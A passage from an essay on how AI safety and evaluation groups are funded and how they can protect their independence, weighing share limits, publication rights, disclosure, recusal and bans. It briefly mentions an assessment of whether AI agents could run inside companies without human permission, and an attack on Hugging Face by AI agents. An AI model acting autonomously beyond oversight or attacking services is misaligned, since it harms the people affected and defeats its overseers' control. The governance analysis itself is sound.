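| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

The panels may disagree less than the gaps suggest, because a panel has less reason to support a group that another has already funded. Still, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, would probably have received far less from the general panel alone.

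A donor with strict exclusions would have refused to fund RAND because it receives federal money, whatever the panels thought. The fund also recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and $289,000 for the centre itself.

The fund's money still depends on Tallinn, even with many recommenders. He provided all of it in 2025, and he or the fund's advisers choose the people who decide which applicants qualify for a full review. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. In 2026 he awarded METR $775,000 and pledged up to $1.4 million more in matching funds. METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees does not cover him, because he is an outside investor.

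In the 2026 grants, Moskovitz and Tallinn used the same process but supported different work. Moskovitz appears to have given the biosecurity group SecureBio $896,000, compared with Tallinn's $31,000. Tallinn gave more than twice as much as Moskovitz to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. METR's grant came from Tallinn alone.

Habryka has since built a platform that takes this further. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that anyone giving at least $100,000 a year can join, follow whichever evaluators they trust and take turns funding the best remaining proposal. The first round was expected to distribute about $20 million, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Tallinn and Moskovitz among the initial funders.

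If one member of such a platform refuses to fund groups with government contracts, the others can see immediately that those groups still need money. This solves the information problem that Good Ventures left, but it doesn't solve the shortage of money. If the donor with the exclusions supplies $15 million of the $20 million, the others have only $5 million for everything it rejects.

### When the state and companies pay

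The Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot support charities in countries considered adversarial to the United States, which presumably include China. Independent safety researchers there have few other sources of funding. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reported in 2026 that they have almost no money, although China has 539 billionaires.

Chinese law explains much of this. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so donors tend to choose approved causes such as health and education. A second law that year required foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved local partner, and put them under the supervision of the security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits had received 80–90% of their money from abroad, but within a few years about the same share came from within China. Companies supplied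 77% of Chinese donations in 2023, compared with 7% in the United States.

In China, safety research has survived mainly inside large state-backed institutions that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced models, and its director leads the country's main working group on AI safety standards. The lab also develops its own models, so safety research competes with that work for staff and computing power. Some companies sell safety services. The body that China presents as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes has no staff or budget of its own and draws on people who work elsewhere.

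This system can produce technical papers, standards and tests that a customer will buy. It offers much less support to a young researcher who wants to spend three years on a question that neither officials nor companies consider important. A ChinaTalk writer met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but says that a graduate who cares about AI risk is still expected to get a "real" job eventually.

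The author calls the problem material, not ideological, but the two are hard to separate when political rules cause the shortage of money. The same rules would limit what independent groups could say even if they were well funded, so China's example cannot show what would happen if Western donors stopped giving. It does suggest that private money matters most for unfashionable ideas, and that refusing everyone with state ties would rule out most of the Chinese researchers who now work in AI safety.

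### The proposals nobody sees

No one can say how much good research has gone unfunded because of exclusions. An outsider would need to know which proposals a donor turned down, how highly its advisers rated them, whether an exclusion was the reason, and whether someone else funded the work. Funders seldom publish any of this.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a partial exception. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn had agreed to fund, so that other donors could act on them. The list shows some of the good work that narrowly missed funding, but it leaves out groups that the recommenders disliked. It also provides little evidence about the effects of exclusions, because the fund supports both political groups and groups that receive government money.

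A donor could measure part of what it loses through an exclusion by asking advisers to score every proposal before anyone checks eligibility. It could then follow the excluded groups for two years to see which ones found other funding. The results would be most useful in the first round. Once the rule was public, ineligible groups would stop applying, and the donor's records would understate the loss more each year.

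## What can protect independence short of a ban?

A research group can take money from a government, a company or a politically active donor and still limit that funder's power over its work. For example, it can cap the funder's share of its budget or insist on a written right to publish. These protections deal with different threats, and a right to publish is little help to a group that would go bankrupt if it used that right.

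### A limit on any one funder's share

People who depend on one funder have a reason to avoid upsetting it, whatever their contract allows. Limiting any one funder's share of a group's budget weakens that reason by making sure the group could survive if the funder left.

Suppose a group spends $1 million a month and holds $2.4 million in reserve. If a ministry that pays 40% of the budget withdraws, the group falls short by $400,000 a month, and its reserve lasts six months. If the ministry had paid 20%, the reserve would have lasted a year. The number of months a reserve lasts is its size divided by the monthly shortfall.

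| Departing funder's share | Monthly gap | How long $2.4 million lasts | Reserve needed to last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 million | 24 months | $1.2 million |
| 20% | $0.2 million | 12 months | $2.4 million |
| 40% | $0.4 million | 6 months | $4.8 million |
| 80% | $0.8 million | 3 months | $9.6 million |

Six months is a short time to replace a large grant, since some funders take nearly that long to decide on an application. Cutting spending by $0.1 million a month would make the reserve last eight months, but the group might lose several researchers.

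Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. Few AI safety groups could meet a limit that low. Among the gifts whose amounts Epoch AI publishes, $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving and about $2.2 million from other donors. Under a 50% limit, Epoch could have accepted only about $2.2 million from Coefficient Giving unless it had found more donors or counted its contract income.

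A limit can also force a group to turn down money just after it has lost other donors. If the ministry pays $2.4 million of the $12 million and other donors then withdraw $3 million, the ministry's share rises from 20% to 27%. To get back to 20%, the group would have to turn down another $750,000. Averaging the share over three years would avoid this. The rule should also count related funders together, because two ministries in the same government may both leave after an election.

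### The right to publish

A publication clause protects against a funder who wants to suppress a finding, but its value depends on its terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR had needed such approval for some earlier work. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

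Until it approved the use of its private information, each company could also leave the project without any announcement. Each could redact that information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement.

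METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, so this pressure came from its need for access. The most worrying term is the one that allows a silent exit, because a company that expected a bad result could withdraw and be left out of the report. Naming the participants at the start would make a withdrawal visible.

An evaluator with full control over its report may still not be free to investigate every question. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the METR investigators who examined the attack on Hugging Face agreed a scope with OpenAI that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. They could publish their findings but could not investigate the training, which may have been the most important cause.

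A grant agreement could give the funder 30 days to read a draft and ask the group to remove specific kinds of secret, such as instructions for making a weapon. After 30 days, the group could publish without further permission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and that their pay never depend on the result. It also suggests that contracts preserve any whistleblowing rights, which matter most if a company ignores a danger the evaluator reported privately.

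Staff may have signed agreements with former employers that limit what they can say. Barnes, METR's founder, signed a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, though she later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. A research group therefore has to ask new staff about such agreements as well as read its own contracts.

### Does disclosure work?

Disclosure tells readers who might have influenced a report and leaves them to judge it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. One reason is cost. EASE's *Consequences of conflict of interest disclosure* (2012), a science editors' summary of a medical journal article, notes that disclosure involves little regulation and is cheaper than more thorough remedies.

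Experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers rewarded for high guesses inflated their figures more when the volunteers knew about this incentive, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. If disclosure leads an adviser to add $4 and the listener subtracts only $2, the listener ends up further from the truth than without disclosure.

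*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two likely reasons for the inflation in further experiments. An adviser may exaggerate to make up for the discount he expects, or he may feel that he has done his duty by giving a warning and so push his own interest harder. The paper also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. For AI safety, this is an argument for having two evaluators with different funders test the same model.

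Unlike the advisers in these experiments, an AI evaluator usually publishes its methods, which other researchers can criticise, and has a reputation to protect. But reputation may help less than hoped. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar experiment with coin jars in which advisers had to worry about their reputations, and they warn that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse. They add that disclosure rules may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That is little comfort here, because an evaluator's clients are often the companies it tests, and some may prefer a lenient report.

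Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that the laboratory evidence is mixed, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection applies well to AI safety, where an evaluator who goes easy on a funder probably believes her own report. A reader who learns of the funding therefore has no lie to look for and no way to know how much to discount the report.

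Disclosure is more promising when the reader is an expert with time to check the work. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) went through review at the RAND Corporation because its authors had financial and institutional conflicts of interest. The reviewers first read the full disclosure statement, then had to judge whether the interviews, workshop and scoring could have favoured the conflicted parties. A legislator who sees a funder's name at the end of a report has neither the instructions nor the expertise to do this.

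What groups disclose also varies. Epoch AI publishes dates and amounts for almost all its large gifts, so anyone can calculate how much it depends on each donor. METR names many of its supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, but gives no amounts on the same page. It does promise to disclose, in each assessment of a company, any conflict of interest it could not remove, so readers see the warning where they need it. But METR also has six levels of confidentiality, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with AI companies among the subjects they cover. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether METR keeps anything important about its funding private.

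### Recusal

Recusal means that someone with a personal stake takes no part in a particular piece of work, as under Apollo Research's rule on staff with financial interests. Some rules also cover family ties. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly.

MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires staff to avoid or mitigate both real and perceived conflicts of interest. A small research group could adopt the same standard, but it would need someone outside the project to apply it, and in a team of eight that person may be a close friend of the researchers involved.

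Recusal is also impractical for a group's leaders. A director who owned shares in OpenAI could not step aside from every decision about OpenAI's models and still run an evaluation group. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity for this reason. Selling removes the financial interest, but early employees of private companies can't always find a buyer.

Recusal doesn't work when a whole organisation has the same conflict. A reporter at Transformer can leave a story about a spouse's employer to a colleague, but Coefficient Giving helps pay everyone's salary, so every colleague shares that tie. Political ties are also difficult, because people can't get rid of their beliefs or past jobs as they can their shares. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists political and ideological conflicts among the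 problems that need more research.

### Letting someone else choose

A funder can influence research by choosing friendly researchers, even if it never contacts them afterwards. One remedy is to let the funder pay but have someone else choose the researchers. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a group that works on AI auditing, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He has also suggested pooled industry funding.

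Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* develops the second idea. AI companies would pay into a common fund for assessments, because philanthropic support is too small and unpredictable. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would bring the companies together and provide the first money. The Forum is well placed to collect the companies' contributions, but because the companies founded it, it should have no say in choosing the evaluators.

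The same arrangement can work with political or government money. A ministry could pay into a fund whose panel of researchers serves fixed terms and chooses its own successors. The ministry could then favour a subject only through the fund's published purpose. OpenAI's gift to the British government's Alignment Project is a similar arrangement for company money, because the AI Security Institute runs the selection.

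Funders can still get around such a panel. The donor may appoint its members, as Jaan Tallinn or his fund's advisers do at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or stop paying after a few unwelcome choices. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and a voluntary fund would also rely on that goodwill. A law could make the payments compulsory. Illinois has taken a partial step by requiring yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028, but the developers will commission the audits themselves.

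Governments may also start choosing the evaluators. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five organisations to assess AI systems in a pilot programme. This would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, but it would let politicians exclude a critical one.

### Separate legal entities

A charity can leave lobbying to a legally separate affiliate with its own board and bank account. This protects donors who want to fund only research. It can also protect the researchers, because the affiliate's donors have no formal power over them.

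Critics seldom treat separately registered organisations as separate. Townhall presented the Center for AI Safety and Humans First as one network despite their separate registration. The separation is more convincing if the affiliate has its own name and staff and no shared directors, but each step costs money. A group with 15 people may not be able to afford a second finance manager, and if the same person runs both organisations, a senator angry at one will probably distrust the other.

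A group could also put government contracts in a separate entity, so that a ministry's confidentiality rules would not apply to the rest of the research. This would not help much if the parent depended on the entity's money, for example to pay half the rent.

### Notice before funding ends

A notice period protects against a sudden loss of income. The group in the earlier example had six months' reserves after losing a ministry that paid 40% of its budget. If the ministry had to give six months' notice and kept paying during that time, the group would have a year to adjust. The notice would be worth $2.4 million, the same as doubling the reserve.

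A notice rule should cover decisions not to renew as well as cancellations, since a funder could otherwise let a grant expire without warning. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's two-year wind-down is unusually generous, but even three months' notice would let a small group finish a report or help its staff find work.

Governments may find it hard to make this promise if a legislature approves the money each year. Private donors can make it more easily, but the promise is worthless if they go bankrupt, as FTX's grantees discovered. Advance notice can even give a funder more influence for a while, because a group that hopes to change the funder's mind has a strong reason to be agreeable until the last payment.

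### How the alternatives compare with a ban

| Protection | Threat it addresses | Main cost | Clarity to outsiders | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share limit | Fear of losing a funder | Money above the limit | Fairly clear | Easy only if the group publishes amounts |
| Right to publish | Suppressed findings | Harder negotiations | Poor, as few people read contracts | Easy only if the contract is public |
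| Disclosure | Hidden funders | Very little | Clear, but hard to interpret | Omissions are hard to find |
| Recusal | Personal interests | Fewer people for each project | Fairly clear | Hard |
| Independent selection | Funders who pick friendly researchers | A separate body to run | Depends on who appoints the panel | Moderate |
| Separate entities | Research money paying for politics | Extra staff and administration | Poor | Tax returns show part of it |
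| Notice period | Sudden loss of income | Less freedom for the funder | Poor | Easy only if the agreement is public |
| Ban | Influence through that source's money | All the money from that source | Very clear | Fairly easy, apart from indirect money |

Most alternatives cost less than a ban, but a strict share limit can cost almost as much. Suppose the $12 million group gets $4.8 million from a ministry, and its other donors will not give more than their current $7.2 million. A ban would cut its budget to $7.2 million. A 20% limit would let it keep $1.8 million of the ministry's money, for a budget of $9 million. The limit would still cost the group $3 million a year, and the group would have to explain why it takes any government money.

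A ban such as "we take no government money" is much easier to explain than a set of safeguards, and a single payment is enough to prove the claim false. An outsider checking the independence of a group with a 20% limit, a publication clause and a recusal policy would need its accounts, contracts and a list of its employees' investments. Few journalists or legislators will ask for all of these, and the group might have to withhold some for privacy reasons.

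A ban is also harder to weaken gradually. A board with a 20% limit may accept 22% to avoid dismissing a good researcher, then 25% the next year because 22% did no harm. Each decision is reasonable, but within a few years the limit means little. A board with a ban has to abandon it openly before taking any of the banned money. METR used to limit gifts from AI company staff and now refuses them, which at least spares it arguments over which donors count as senior.

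The research on disclosure gives this view some support. Don Moore, who co-authored the coin-jar experiments, argued in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people should try harder to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of only disclosing them. Brundage is most confident that some explicit policy is better than drifting towards company money and weak standards, and he cites financial auditing as a warning.

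AVERI, Brundage's own group, has an explicit ban with the same gap as METR's. It refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. It took no pay for a 2026 test of a Google model. The test used encrypted hardware to hide the questions from Google and the model from AVERI. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. This was reasonable because the main purpose was to try out the method, but the public learned nothing about whether the model was safe. AVERI would have needed a right to publish the score to tell them.
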